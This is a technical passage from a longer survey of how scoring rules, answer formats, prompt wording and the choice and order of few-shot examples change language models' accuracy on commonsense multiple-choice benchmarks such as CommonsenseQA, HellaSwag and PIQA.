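On CommonsenseQA, the 13-billion-parameter model scores higher with mutual information (58.5%) than the 175-billion-parameter model does with the token mean (57.4%). A reader who took these two figures from different papers would wrongly rank the smaller model higher. The scoring rule also changes how much accuracy appears to improve with size. From the smallest model to the largest, HellaSwag accuracy rises by 35.8 points under the token mean and by 19.3 under mutual information.

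Holtzman and colleagues attribute the HellaSwag result to how the wrong endings were made. Many are on topic but strange in themselves, so a model can reject them without checking whether they fit the description. Mutual information largely cancels this evidence, because a strange ending is also unlikely after the neutral text. The high answer-only scores on HellaSwag fit this explanation. For the largest GPT-3, mutual information was the best rule or tied for best on 10 of the study's 16 test sets.

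"Surface Form Competition" uses COPA, a set of questions about causes and effects, to check whether correct answers score low because other wordings take some of their probability. One item asks why the bar closed, and the options are "it was crowded" and "it was 3 AM". In the reversed item, the model scores "the bar closed" after "it was 3 AM so" and after "it was crowded so". The scored text is the same for both options, so no wording can take probability from another. Replacing "3 AM" with "3:30AM" lowered the log-probability from about −16 to about −20 in the original item, but left it at about −12 in the reversed item.

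Holtzman and colleagues conclude that competition is the main reason the total and the token mean lag behind. Their accuracies support this less clearly than the single example does. If competition lowers the total's accuracy, reversing the items should raise it, but accuracy rose for four of the eight models, fell for three and stayed the same for one. For the largest GPT-3, the total scored 85.2% on the original items and 83.6% on the reversed ones, while mutual information scored 89.2% on the originals. Holtzman and colleagues suggest that the reversed sentences may be less natural, but if so, the experiment can't separate that effect from the effect of competition.

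### Putting more probability on the listed options

Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, found a way to limit how much competition could matter. They add up the probabilities of all the listed options. Whatever is left over is the most that synonyms could have taken. If the leftover is smaller than the lead of the top option over the runner-up, competition cannot have changed the answer:

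$$1 - \sum_{y} P(y \mid x) < P(y_{\text{top}} \mid x) - P(y_{\text{second}} \mid x)$$

Suppose "whirlpool bath" has probability 0.55 and "puddle" 0.35, which leaves 0.10 for everything else. Even if all of that belonged to synonyms of "puddle", the option would reach only 0.45. In the invented item above, the three options have probabilities of about 0.135, 0.008 and 0.007, which leaves 0.85. The lead is only 0.127, so competition among synonyms could have changed the answer.

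They raised the probability on the listed options by writing the options into the prompt and adding solved examples. The tests covered six models and three benchmarks, one of which was CommonsenseQA. Showing the options worked as intended, and in one format nearly all of the probability landed on them after a single solved example. Accuracy did not always follow. Wiegreffe and colleagues computed the rank correlation between the two quantities for each model, across prompt formats and numbers of examples. It is 1 when more probability on the options always goes with higher accuracy, and −1 when it always goes with lower accuracy. On CommonsenseQA the results were:

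| Model | Type | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 curie | base | −0.88 |
| OPT 30B | base | −0.91 |
| GPT-3 davinci | base | −0.62 |
| GPT-3 davinci-instruct-beta | instruction-tuned | −0.63 |
| FLAN-T5 XXL | instruction-tuned | 1.00 |
| GPT-3 text-davinci-003 | instruction-tuned | 0.86 |

FLAN-T5's perfect correlation deserves less weight than the others, because its training data included CommonsenseQA.

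One reason for the split is that listing the answer options mostly shows the model which wordings are allowed, while the question helps it choose the right one. On MMLU, a set of exam questions, listing the options without the question raised the average probability the model gave them from 0% to 67%, but raised accuracy only from about 24% to 30%. Adding the question raised accuracy by about 12 points and probability by only about 3.

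Competition may still lower the accuracy of base models. The experiment reduced competition by listing the options in the prompt, and base models are often bad at using such a list, so the unfamiliar format may have lowered accuracy more than the reduced competition raised it. When the prompt didn't list the options, scoring with mutual information always improved accuracy in these tests. Wiegreffe and colleagues therefore recommend scoring base models with mutual information and without listing the options. For the strongest instruction-tuned models, they recommend listing the options and leaving the probabilities uncorrected.

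Mutual information also has a bias. An option that is a good answer to many questions, such as a very common object, is likely after the neutral text, so dividing by that probability lowers its score more. Wiegreffe and colleagues describe this as competition among questions for the same answer.

### How far the rule moves a score

Hoffmann and colleagues measured the effect of their evaluation choices on a model with 7.1 billion parameters, which they used because Gopher was too slow for so many runs. They varied the scoring rule, the prompt format, and whether to score the whole text or only the answer. They changed one choice at a time without trying every combination, so the true ranges are at least as wide as those below. The last column is the gain in zero-shot accuracy from using Gopher, about forty times larger, instead of the 7.1-billion-parameter model. The worst and best scores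 are in percent, and the other two columns are in points:

| Benchmark | Worst choices | Best choices | Difference | Gain from the larger model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 50.8 | 70.5 | 19.7 | 9.6 |
| PIQA | 62.5 | 78.7 | 16.2 | 3.1 |
| Social IQa | 43.9 | 48.5 | 4.6 | 2.1 |
| WinoGrande | 59.7 | 62.0 | 2.3 | 6.5 |

On three of the four benchmarks, the evaluation choices changed the score more than a fortyfold increase in model size did. The scoring rule mattered most overall. Averaging over the answer's tokens gave the best results on most benchmarks, though summing over them was slightly better on WinoGrande. On Social IQa, turning the questions into statements made the largest difference.

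In a larger comparison, Ai2's *OLMES* scored fifteen base models under all four rules, with five fixed solved examples in the prompt. The accuracies below are averages over the models, in percent. The drop, in percentage points, is how far accuracy falls on average when the tester uses one rule per benchmark for all models instead of the best rule for each model.

| Benchmark | Total | Token mean | Character mean | Mutual information | Best rule, by number of models | Fixed rule | Cost |
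|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 57.5 | 73.0 | 74.5 | 61.2 | character mean, 15 | character mean | 0.0 |
| PIQA | 76.8 | 77.3 | 77.6 | 64.1 | character mean, 7; token mean, 7 | character mean | 0.2 |
| Social IQa | 51.5 | 56.2 | 57.4 | 53.0 | character mean, 13 | character mean | 0.1 |
| CommonsenseQA | 66.6 | 65.3 | 67.6 | 68.4 | mutual information, 8; character mean, 5 | mutual information | 0.6 |

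WinoGrande is missing because the rule makes no difference there. The OLMES procedure puts each name into the blank and scores only the rest of the sentence, which is identical for both options. (Hoffmann and colleagues scored the name as well, so their two continuations differed and the rule could matter.)

The average costs are small, which is a good argument for fixing one rule. But an average can hide large effects on individual models. The CommonsenseQA scores of four of the fifteen, in percent, are:

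| Model | Total | Token mean | Character mean | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 70.5 | 68.4 | 72.7 | 74.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | 72.0 | 73.5 | 74.2 | 69.9 |
| OLMo 7B | 69.0 | 67.9 | 70.0 | 70.8 |
| OLMo 7B, April 2024 version | 71.6 | 59.0 | 63.5 | 70.4 |

Llama 3 8B beats Llama 2 7B under three scoring rules but loses by 4.3 points under mutual information, the rule OLMES prescribes for this benchmark. Developers compare pairs like the two OLMo models to decide whether a new version is an improvement. The newer OLMo model scores 2.6 points higher than the older one under the total but 8.9 points lower under the token mean.

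Dividing by length lowers the newer OLMo's score by 12.6 points, so on at least 12.6% of the questions the model switches from the right answer to a wrong one. The wrong answer must be longer, because an option with a lower total log-probability can have a higher mean per token only if it has more tokens. The older version's score falls by only 1.1 points, because it gains almost as many right answers from the division as it loses.

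The rule that gives the highest scores is also not necessarily the best measure of common sense. The same problem appears outside common sense, in BoolQ, which has only yes-or-no questions. The character mean gave the highest score there for seven of the fifteen models, but "yes" has one more letter than "no", so dividing by characters favors "yes" regardless of the question. For this reason, OLMES used the total instead of the character mean.

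PIQA's low scores under mutual information probably come from the opposite problem. A plan like the tin-can pillow is also unlikely after the neutral text, so mutual information gives a model little credit for rejecting it. Hoffmann and colleagues accept mutual information as an alternative to reporting the gap to the answer-only baseline, because it already accounts for the probability of the answer alone. For PIQA and HellaSwag, reporting the gap seems better, because readers can see the original score and decide how much of it to discount.

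### A gain that came mostly from the scoring

In 2020, Vered Shwartz and colleagues tried to improve GPT-2's answers on Social IQa by adding statements about everyday life to the text at test time. GPT-2 scored 41.1% without them and 47.5% with statements from COMET, a model that generates entries for a commonsense knowledge base. This looked like evidence that GPT-2 lacked knowledge the statements supplied.

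When Hoffmann and colleagues tuned the evaluation choices for GPT-2, it scored 46.7% without any added statements. Against this stronger baseline, the apparent gain of 6.4 points shrinks to 0.8. They didn't report a GPT-2 run that combined the better scoring with the added statements, so this comparison alone can't show that the statements are useless. They did test the combination on five of their own models, with up to 7.1 billion parameters. Statements from COMET changed accuracy by between −0.2 and +0.6 points, while entries from ConceptNet, the graph behind CommonsenseQA, lowered it by 1.4 to 2.4 points.

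Hoffmann and colleagues single out the choice of which text to score. They scored only the answer, given the question, whereas Shwartz and colleagues had scored the question and answer together. This choice doesn't affect comparisons of total log-probability, because the question adds the same amount to every option, but it can greatly affect comparisons of the token mean. Suppose the question in the invented item has 20 tokens and a log-probability of −60. Scoring the question and answer together gives A a mean of −62.0/21, or −2.95, and B a mean of −64.8/24, or −2.70. Even if B were much less likely, with a total of −9.0 instead of −4.8, its mean would be −69.0/24, or −2.88, still higher than A's. The answer's tokens are easier to predict than the question's, so each additional one raises the mean, which favors the longest option largely regardless of whether it is right.

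### What the software reports

Most testers use a package such as the Language Model Evaluation Harness, from the research group EleutherAI, instead of writing these formulas themselves. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) describes how it works. The harness joins the question and one option, removes the last token, and runs the model once on the result. At each position the model gives probabilities for the next token, and the harness adds up the log-probabilities of the option's tokens. A question with four options takes at most four runs. A single-token option needs no extra run, because its probability is already in the output for another option.

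The harness then reports accuracy under several names:

- `acc` uses the total.
- `acc_norm` divides the total by the option's length.
- `acc_mutual_info` subtracts the log-probability of the option after a neutral text, which may be empty, a marker for the start of a text, or a placeholder such as "Answer:".

The length used in `acc_norm` needs checking because sources describe it differently. Biderman and colleagues say it is measured in bytes, while the OLMES researchers say characters. The current LM Evaluation Harness documentation lists `acc_bytes` separately from a metric that divides by characters. For plain English text the two lengths are the same, because each character takes one byte. Accented letters take two bytes and most Chinese characters three, so the choice can matter for benchmarks in other languages.

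The harness deliberately leaves out the token mean because, as EleutherAI's *multiple choice normalization* explains, two models could assign the same probability to every string and still get different scores if their tokenizers split the strings differently. The OLMES researchers reply that the rule only has to rank the options for one model, whose tokenizer stays the same. For comparing models, EleutherAI's objection is stronger, since a difference in accuracy that comes only from the tokenizer doesn't reflect what either model knows. In the OLMES averages, though, accuracy under the token mean and the character mean differs by at most 2.3 points on the commonsense benchmarks. The gap can be larger for a single model, and reaches 4.5 points for the newer OLMo on CommonsenseQA.

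The *Metric List* for Lighteval, Hugging Face's evaluation package, recommends normalizing by length when comparing answer options by log-probability. That advice suits HellaSwag, but on CommonsenseQA, Llama 3 8B ranks ahead of Llama 2 7B with the character mean and behind it with the OLMES rule for cloze scoring.

Spaces can also change a score. A tokenizer may split the question and the option differently when it processes them separately rather than as one text, which may give the model a sequence that was rare in its training. The harness avoids most of these cases by moving any space at the end of the question to the start of the option. The OLMES procedure includes that space in the option's length. An accuracy figure is therefore reproducible only if the tester reports the scoring rule, any neutral text, exactly which text was scored, and the software version.

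## Scoring the answer text or asking for a letter

Falcon-7B, a base model from 2023, gets 73.4% of CommonsenseQA questions right when the tester scores the text of each option. When the prompt lists the options under letters and the tester scores the letter, it gets 20.2%, about chance for five options. None of the scoring rules in the previous section changed a score that much.

### One question in two formats

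*OLMES* illustrates the two formulations with a school science question about which material makes up most of the Earth's core.

| | Cloze formulation | Lettered formulation |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The question, then "Answer:" | The question, the lines "A. basalt", "B. iron", "C. magma" and "D. quartz", then "Answer:" |
| Text the tester scores | "basalt", "iron", "magma", "quartz" | "A", "B", "C", "D" |
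| Runs of the model | Up to four, or eight with mutual information | One |
| Correct result | "iron" scores highest | "B" is the likeliest letter |

The cloze formulation suits a base model, which only has to continue a text. But the prompt doesn't include the other three options when the model scores "iron", so the model can't compare them. It also can't judge an option like "none of the above", which is right or wrong depending on the rest of the list.

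Robinson, Rytting and Wingate (2022), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering*, add that cloze scoring gives a right answer a lower score when its wording is unusual, as with "whirlpool bath" in the previous section. They tested this with Codex, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained further on code, by randomly changing the case of letters in the answer options. On OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, Codex's best cloze score fell from 65.2% to 49.6%, while its lettered score fell only from 82.4% to 79.8%.

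The lettered formulation requires the model to find the right answer and then connect it to its letter. Robinson and colleagues call this second step symbol binding. A question in *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024) isolates it by including the answer in the prompt. The prompt states that corn is yellow and asks what color corn is, but the model still has to turn "yellow" into "A".

Many base models are bad at matching letters to the options they label. Robinson and colleagues gave GPT-3 a question with the options pizza, lollipop and French beans, and it chose "A", for pizza. With the order reversed, it chose "A" again, which now meant French beans. They then put 100 OpenBookQA questions to several models in all 24 orders of the four options and counted how often each model chose its most common option for each question. GPT-2 stayed close to the 25% expected from guessing, GPT-3 did better,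 and Codex did about twice as well as GPT-3.

A model's ability to answer by letter can outweigh differences in knowledge. With five solved examples, GPT-3 scored 57.4% on OpenBookQA under its best cloze scoring rule and Codex scored 65.6%, a gap of 8 points. When the models answered with letters, GPT-3 scored 41.4% and Codex 83.0%, a gap of 42 points. Codex's extra training was on Python files, which are unlikely to have taught it that much school science.

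### When letters start to work

A model can learn the lettered format partway through pretraining. *OLMES* tracked OLMo-7B-0424, the April 2024 version of OLMo 7B, on MMLU exam questions. Its lettered score stayed at chance until about 400 billion training tokens, while its cloze score was already informative. The lettered score then overtook the cloze score, which levelled off. The finished model scored 54.4% with letters and 42.4% with cloze.

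Finished models show the same split. On ARC-Challenge, a set of harder school science questions, eight of the nine weakest models among the fifteen in *OLMES* scored between 24% and 28% with letters, where guessing gets about 25%. Their cloze scores ran from 31% to 50%. The ninth, StableLM2-1.6B, reached 50.6% with letters. Llama 3 70B, the strongest model, scored 93.7% with letters and 69.0% with cloze, so cloze made its error rate look about five times as high.

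The commonsense benchmarks cross over at different points, or not at all. Each cell below gives the lettered score and then the cloze score, in percent, with five solved examples in the prompt:

| Model | CommonsenseQA | Social IQa | PIQA | HellaSwag | WinoGrande |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 7B | 20.2 / 73.4 | 33.9 / 60.1 | 50.5 / 79.0 | 27.7 / 79.0 | 49.0 / 71.3 |
| Llama 2 13B | 68.1 / 74.0 | 65.9 / 63.6 | 74.0 / 80.2 | 62.4 / 83.9 | 56.1 / 74.9 |
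| Llama 3 8B | 73.9 / 69.9 | 70.2 / 62.6 | 77.3 / 81.6 | 63.8 / 81.8 | 61.6 / 76.2 |
| OLMo 7B, April 2024 | 85.8 / 70.4 | 76.1 / 54.9 | 65.6 / 80.3 | 50.0 / 80.1 | 56.2 / 73.6 |
| Llama 3 70B | 83.2 / 75.8 | 78.9 / 65.6 | 91.6 / 83.1 | 89.1 / 89.5 | 79.6 / 84.1 |

Asking for a letter gives higher accuracy than scoring the answer text for six of the fifteen models on Social IQa, for five on CommonsenseQA, and only for Llama 3 70B on PIQA. It does so for none of the fifteen on HellaSwag or WinoGrande, though Llama 3 70B does nearly as well with letters on HellaSwag. *OLMES* suggests this is because, in cloze form, these two benchmarks are exactly the task the model trained on, which is to find the most natural continuation of a text. In its larger comparison of forty models, letters gave higher accuracy for four models on HellaSwag and for one on WinoGrande. The model that did better with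 letters on WinoGrande, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, scored 97.5% on HellaSwag, above the human score of 95.6%.

The original OLMo 7B scored 20.8% on CommonsenseQA with letters. The April version scored 65 points higher with letters but 0.4 points lower with cloze scoring. It also beats Llama 3 70B by 2.6 points with letters but trails it by 5.4 with cloze scoring. Some of its lead with letters probably comes from practice with the format rather than from knowing more about everyday objects.

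Recent papers report that small models need the cloze formulation, and that more training text doesn't always change this. *OPEN-1B* (2026) describes a rerun of OLMo 2 1B that still scored only 26.9% on MMLU with letters after 4 trillion training tokens, ten times the amount at which the 7-billion-parameter model had begun to use letters. *FineWeb2* (2025), a paper on a multilingual training dataset, uses cloze scoring because letters give random results early in training. In *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026) found cloze clearly the most informative format for models with 2 billion parameters, with letters becoming more competitive from 7 billion upward. *Counting and Min-Cost Encoding for Tokenization in Large Language Models* (2026) uses cloze scoring for all seven of its multiple-choice benchmarks because base models usually need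 solved examples before they will answer with a letter.

The choice of benchmark matters even more without examples. In *Models Know Models Best*, Lee, Jung and colleagues (2026) tested 22 Qwen 3, Llama 3 and Mistral models zero-shot. The models averaged 34.4% with letters and 70.8% with cloze on HellaSwag, but 69.4% with letters and 39.7% with cloze on CommonsenseQA. That last figure is suspiciously low, since the much weaker Pythia 1B reached 50.9% with cloze in *OLMES*. Lee and colleagues gave no solved examples and divided by the number of tokens, and the sample cloze prompt they print for an exam question has no "Answer:" before the option. At least part of the 30-point gap on CommonsenseQA is therefore probably due to a weak cloze set-up.

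### The same benchmark in two published sources

Developers moved from cloze to letters on ARC-Challenge as models improved, and kept the benchmark's name. *OLMES* collected published scores for two of Meta's models:

| Source | Solved examples | Formulation | Llama 2 13B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard | 25 | Cloze | 59.4 | 60.2 |
| Meta's Llama 3 model card | 25 | Lettered | 67.6 | 78.6 |

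Llama 2 13B and Llama 3 8B appear about equally good at school science on the leaderboard, but Llama 3 8B appears 11 points better on the model card. Both sources could describe their figures as "25-shot ARC-Challenge". Someone who compared Llama 2 13B's score from the model card with Llama 3 8B's score from the leaderboard would put the older model seven points ahead.

On CommonsenseQA, the scoring method can reverse the order of two models even when all the scores come from one source. In the table of commonsense scores above, Llama 2 13B leads Llama 3 8B by 4.1 points with cloze scoring and trails it by 5.8 points when the models are asked for a letter.

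### Favorite letters

Lettered scores also depend on where the right answer sits in the list. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, moved the right answer of every MMLU question to A and tested the models without solved examples, then did the same for B, C and D. Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues (2024), in *When Benchmarks are Targets*, ran the same experiment on eleven models, including six that Zheng and colleagues also studied. Four of the results, in percent:

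| Model | Study | Original order | All A | All B | All C | All D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 30B | Zheng and colleagues | 53.1 | 68.2 | 54.1 | 50.1 | 41.2 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Zheng and colleagues | 67.2 | 65.3 | 68.5 | 74.2 | 60.9 |
| Llama 2 7B | Alzahrani and colleagues | 41.8 | 66.4 | 30.4 | 36.3 | 23.4 |
| Yi 34B | Alzahrani and colleagues | 73.4 | 66.2 | 75.2 | 78.1 | 73.9 |

Of the eleven models Alzahrani tested, Yi 34B ranks first and Llama 2 7B last when the answer choices are in their original order. When every correct answer is placed at A, Llama 2 7B ranks first.

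A model could favor the letter A or whatever option comes first. To separate these explanations, Zheng and colleagues shuffled the letters, for example to B, D, A, C. They measured bias as the standard deviation of a model's accuracy across the questions whose answer is A, B, C or D. For GPT-3.5 Turbo on MMLU, shuffling the letters barely changed this figure (5.5 to 5.1), but removing them and having the model write out its choice cut it to 1.0. They conclude that the letters are a main cause of the bias. For LLaMA 30B and Falcon 40B, though, a marked preference for certain positions in the list remained. When Alzahrani and colleagues replaced the letters with rare symbols, bias changed unpredictably from model to model, so the two causes are harder to separate than the GPT-3.5 result suggests.

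Ordinary shuffling of the answer options can also change how models rank. Alzahrani and colleagues shuffled the options in three MMLU subjects, after editing out any option that referred to another. Five of the eleven models changed rank, and Yi 6B fell from third to ninth. Each subject has only about a hundred questions, so some of the movement is noise.

An answer key that uses each letter equally often stops a model's preference for one letter from inflating its total score, but the preference still makes the model miss questions it might otherwise have answered correctly. LLaMA 30B's four scores with the correct answer always at A, always at B, and so on average 53.4%, almost the same as its 53.1% in the original order. GPT-3.5 Turbo's four scores average exactly its original 67.2%. *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) reports a similar match on teaching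 questions, where some models avoided D.

To recover those questions, the tester can rotate the options through the letters and average. For a question with n options, the score of option o is

$$\text{score}(o) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{k=1}^{n} P(\text{the letter next to } o \text{ in rotation } k \mid \text{the prompt with rotation } k)$$

Rotating the options so that each appears once under every letter takes n runs for a question with n options, instead of one. Zheng and colleagues propose a method that needs less computation, which estimates a model's preference for each letter from about 5% of the questions and divides it out of the model's scores on the rest. *OLMES* does not rotate the options because the small gain in reliability did not justify the extra computation.

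Alzahrani and colleagues recommend a hybrid method that lists the options in the prompt but scores their full text. It reduced bias on MMLU and ARC-Challenge but usually lowered accuracy somewhat. They acknowledge that rankings based on it can still shift.

### Keeping the better of two scores

*OLMES* tests each model with both the cloze format, which scores the answer text, and the letter format, and keeps the higher score on each benchmark. A tester can then put a small base model and a large one in the same table without giving the small one a meaningless score. The rule also handles models that strongly favor one letter, since they score near chance in the letter format and their cloze score is used instead.

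The rule works well when one formulation has plainly failed. Falcon's 20.2% on CommonsenseQA contains almost no information about what Falcon knows, so little is lost by dropping it. The rule works less well when the two scores are close, because it then picks whichever is higher by chance. Ai2's *OLMES LLM Evaluation Standard (v0.1)* includes a sample run for Pythia 1B in which the rule keeps the cloze score on nine benchmarks and the lettered score on the yes-or-no questions of BoolQ. The two BoolQ scores were 56.8% and 56.6%, a difference of two questions in a thousand.

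If both formulations have the same true accuracy and independent errors with standard deviation s, the higher score exceeds the true accuracy by s/√π on average. For PIQA, where *OLMES* puts the standard error at about 1.3 points, this bias is 0.7 points. The real figure should be smaller, because both formulations use the same questions and their errors are partly correlated. The bias still matters when a developer is comparing checkpoints a point apart, because it only raises the results of models whose two scores are close.

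A larger problem is that the rule can give two models scores from different tests. On CommonsenseQA, it gives Llama 2 13B its cloze score of 74.0% and Llama 3 8B its lettered score of 73.9%. But Llama 2 13B leads by at least four points when both models are scored with cloze, and Llama 3 8B leads by at least four when both are scored with letters. On average over the ten *OLMES* benchmarks, Llama 3 8B trails by 0.4 points with cloze, leads by 6.9 with letters and leads by 4.7 under the rule.

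Lee and colleagues object that picking the better format for each benchmark describes the difference without explaining it. They trained a classifier to choose a format for each question, and report average gains of 5.7 points on HellaSwag, 7.0 on WinoGrande and 7.4 on PIQA over the better single format. These gains are hard to interpret because the classifier's input includes the position of the correct answer. If a model nearly always picks A, the classifier can send questions whose answer is A to the lettered format, where the model will get them right through that bias alone. This may be why Qwen3 0.6B, which scores about 53% on WinoGrande in its better format, rises to 81.2% with the classifier.

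Ai2 has since moved to a fixed format for each benchmark. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger and colleagues use letters for CommonsenseQA, PIQA and Social IQa, and cloze for HellaSwag and WinoGrande, whichever model they are testing. For small models, which can't yet answer by letter, they track the negative log-probability of the correct answer divided by its length in bytes. This measure shows gradual progress, but not whether the model scores the right answer above the wrong ones.

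When comparing two base models, using the same format for both seems better than taking each model's higher score across formats, as long as both models score well above chance in that format. That usually means cloze for models of one or two billion parameters and for early checkpoints. For larger models, the *Olmo 3* assignment of formats to benchmarks is a reasonable default, except that PIQA still favored cloze for most of the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models in *OLMES*. Running both formats and reporting both scores takes little extra work, and would show readers that they can't tell from CommonsenseQA whether Llama 2 13B or Llama 3 8B has more common sense.

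## Writing the prompt and choosing the examples

Two testers who both use cloze scoring on CommonsenseQA can still give a model different text. The benchmark supplies a question and five options, and each tester chooses the words and punctuation around them and whether any solved examples come first. Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) point out in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* that papers rarely report these choices, on the assumption that they matter little compared with the differences between models.

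### Turning a question into text

One approach is to replace the question with an unfinished sentence such as "Tracy is", as Hoffmann and colleagues did for Social IQa. They tried similar rules on PIQA. The rewriting helped most on Social IQa, whose answers were also the hardest of the four benchmarks for Gopher to predict. A simpler approach keeps the question and puts one label before it and another before the answer. With either approach, Hoffmann and colleagues found that capitals and punctuation mattered, and they corrected both by hand in all four benchmarks.

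*OLMES* puts "Question:" before the question and "Answer:" after it, except that PIQA items begin with "Goal:", the dataset's own term. Cloze prompts for HellaSwag and WinoGrande have no labels, because those items already read as running text. In the lettered formulation, HellaSwag items get the line "Choose the best continuation:" and WinoGrande items begin with "Fill in the blank:". Each option letter has a space in front of it so that it is the same token as the letter scored after "Answer:". Some tokenizers, such as Llama 2's, produce different tokens for an "A" at the start of a line and an "A" after a space.

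Lin, Mihaylov and colleagues (2021), in *Few-shot Learning with Multilingual Generative Language Models*, measured how much the connecting words matter on XCOPA, which translates the cause-and-effect questions of COPA into eleven languages. Their English prompt joins the statement to each option with "because" or "so", and their Chinese prompt uses the Chinese equivalents. They tried both prompts on questions in several languages, with a Meta model of 7.5 billion parameters. Guessing gets 50%, and the results in percent were:

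| Language of the questions | English prompt, no examples | Chinese prompt, no examples | English prompt, 4 examples | Chinese prompt, 4 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 69.0 | 63.0 | 73.2 | 71.0 |
| Chinese | 63.0 | 69.0 | 66.8 | 67.6 |
| Thai | 53.0 | 50.0 | 57.4 | 57.8 |
| Swahili | 54.0 | 47.0 | 58.2 | 54.2 |

The development set has only 100 questions per language, so a six-point difference is six questions. Still, the gap between the prompts shrinks in all four languages when four solved examples are added, which suggests that examples partly make up for awkward wording.

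### Changing only the formatting

Sclar and colleagues studied the effect of changing a prompt's formatting while keeping its wording the same. They treated a prompt as a set of fields, each with a name such as "Passage", a separator such as a colon, and a slot for the text. They varied the separators, the spacing, the capitalization of the field names, and the style of the option labels, for example "(A)", "[A]" or a Roman numeral. They kept the solved examples and their order fixed.

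One study tested ten random prompt formats on each of 53 tasks, 19 of them multiple-choice and 34 classification, and measured the spread, which is accuracy under the best format minus accuracy under the worst. The median spread was 7.5 points. On a fifth of the tasks it was at least 15 points in every Llama 2 setting, and the largest, for Llama 2 13B, was 76. Larger models, more solved examples and instruction tuning did not eliminate the problem.

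Chance alone will put the best of ten scores a few points above the worst, which inflates small spreads, but it can't explain a spread of 15 points, let alone 76. The true range is probably wider than the measured one, because ten formats can't cover everything a reasonable tester might write. The median combines multiple-choice tasks with classification, where the model answers with one of a few fixed labels, so it is a poor guide to how much HellaSwag or PIQA scores would change.

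### What solved examples add

For commonsense benchmarks, the best evidence on the number of examples comes from Hoffmann and colleagues. They drew examples at random from each benchmark's training set, repeated the draw five to ten times and averaged the results. Here are their two largest models, in percent:

| Benchmark | Model | No examples | 1 example | 10 examples | 64 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
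| HellaSwag | 7.1B | 69.5 | 67.6 | 67.9 | 67.9 |
| HellaSwag | Gopher, 280B | 79.1 | 77.8 | 79.2 | 79.3 |
| PIQA | 7.1B | 77.4 | 75.5 | 77.6 | 78.1 |
| PIQA | Gopher, 280B | 80.5 | 79.3 | 81.4 | 81.5 |
| Social IQa | 7.1B | 48.1 | 48.1 | 52.9 | 54.2 |
| Social IQa | Gopher, 280B | 50.2 | 50.2 | 55.3 | 57.5 |
| WinoGrande | 7.1B | 64.6 | 62.1 | 63.1 | 62.0 |
| WinoGrande | Gopher, 280B | 71.1 | 69.2 | 71.4 | 74.6 |

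Scores varied very little between draws. For Gopher, 64 examples added 0.2 points on HellaSwag, 1.0 on PIQA, 3.5 on WinoGrande and 7.3 on Social IQa. For GPT-3, 50 examples added under 1.5 points on HellaSwag and PIQA and 7.5 on WinoGrande. A single example lowered the score in six of the table's eight rows and raised it in none.

Solved examples also change the gap between models. On WinoGrande, Gopher leads the smaller model by 6.5 points without examples and by 12.6 points with sixty-four, because the examples help Gopher and hurt the smaller model. The scores alone can't show whether Gopher is twice as far ahead in common sense or just better at using examples.

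Published scores are often based on different numbers of examples. *OLMES* notes that the Open LLM Leaderboard gives models ten examples on HellaSwag, while HELM, Stanford's evaluation suite, gives none. Going from none to ten would change Gopher's score by 0.1 points, but the 7.1-billion-parameter model in the same family would lose 1.6 points, about the difference developers look for between two checkpoints.

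### Swings of forty points from the order of examples

Results on other tasks are far less stable. In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) gave GPT-3 a few film reviews labelled "Positive" or "Negative" and asked for the label of a new one. With a negative review followed by a positive one as examples, the 2.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 scored 88.5%. Reversing the order lowered its score to 51.3%, which is about chance. With four examples, changing only their order could raise its accuracy from 54.3% to 93.4%. Even with sixteen examples, accuracy varied widely on several tasks.

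They traced the swings to three biases:

- Majority-label bias is a preference for the label that appears most often among the examples.
- Recency bias is a preference for labels near the end of the prompt, and it can be the stronger of the two. After three positive reviews and one negative one, the model called nearly 90% of new reviews negative.
- Common-token bias is a preference for words that are frequent in the training text. When sorting texts into fourteen equally common topics, GPT-3 chose "book" eleven times as often as "artist".

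Their correction, contextual calibration, measures the bias and divides it out. The tester keeps the solved examples in place but puts in an empty input such as "N/A" where the new review would go. Any preference the model still shows must come from the examples, the format or the label words. For a label y and an input x, the calibrated score is

$$\text{score}(y) = \frac{P(y \mid \text{examples}, x)}{P(y \mid \text{examples}, \text{"N/A"})}$$

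With one pair of examples, GPT-3 gave "N/A" a 61.8% chance of being positive. Suppose it then gives a real review a 55% chance of being positive and a 45% chance of being negative. Without calibration, the answer is "Positive". Calibration divides each probability by the matching probability for "N/A", which gives 0.55/0.618 = 0.89 for positive and 0.45/0.382 = 1.18 for negative, so the answer becomes "Negative".

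This is the mutual information rule with the solved examples included in the neutral text. With only "Answer:" as the neutral text, the rule corrects for the model's general preference for common words but not for the bias that the examples introduce.

Calibration raised accuracy by up to 30 points. On sorting news into four topics, with four examples in the prompt, the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 went from 61.0% to 85.9%, and the standard deviation across sets of examples fell from 10.9 to 1.3 points. On film reviews, the smaller GPT-3 rose from 59.1% to 79.9%, but the standard deviation fell only from 10.2 to 7.8 points.

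Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, also found that calibration left a large variance. They tried all 24 orders of four film reviews, two of each label, on several sizes of GPT-2 and GPT-3. A good order for one model was often bad for another. One order scored 88.7% on the largest GPT-2 and 51.6% on the next size down. Between the 2.7- and 175-billion-parameter versions of GPT-3, the rank correlation of the 24 scores was 0.05, so knowing which orders suit one is almost no help in choosing an order for the other. *Order Matters* (2025), which separated the effect of order from the effect of the choice of examples, likewise found it hard to identify orders that work well everywhere.

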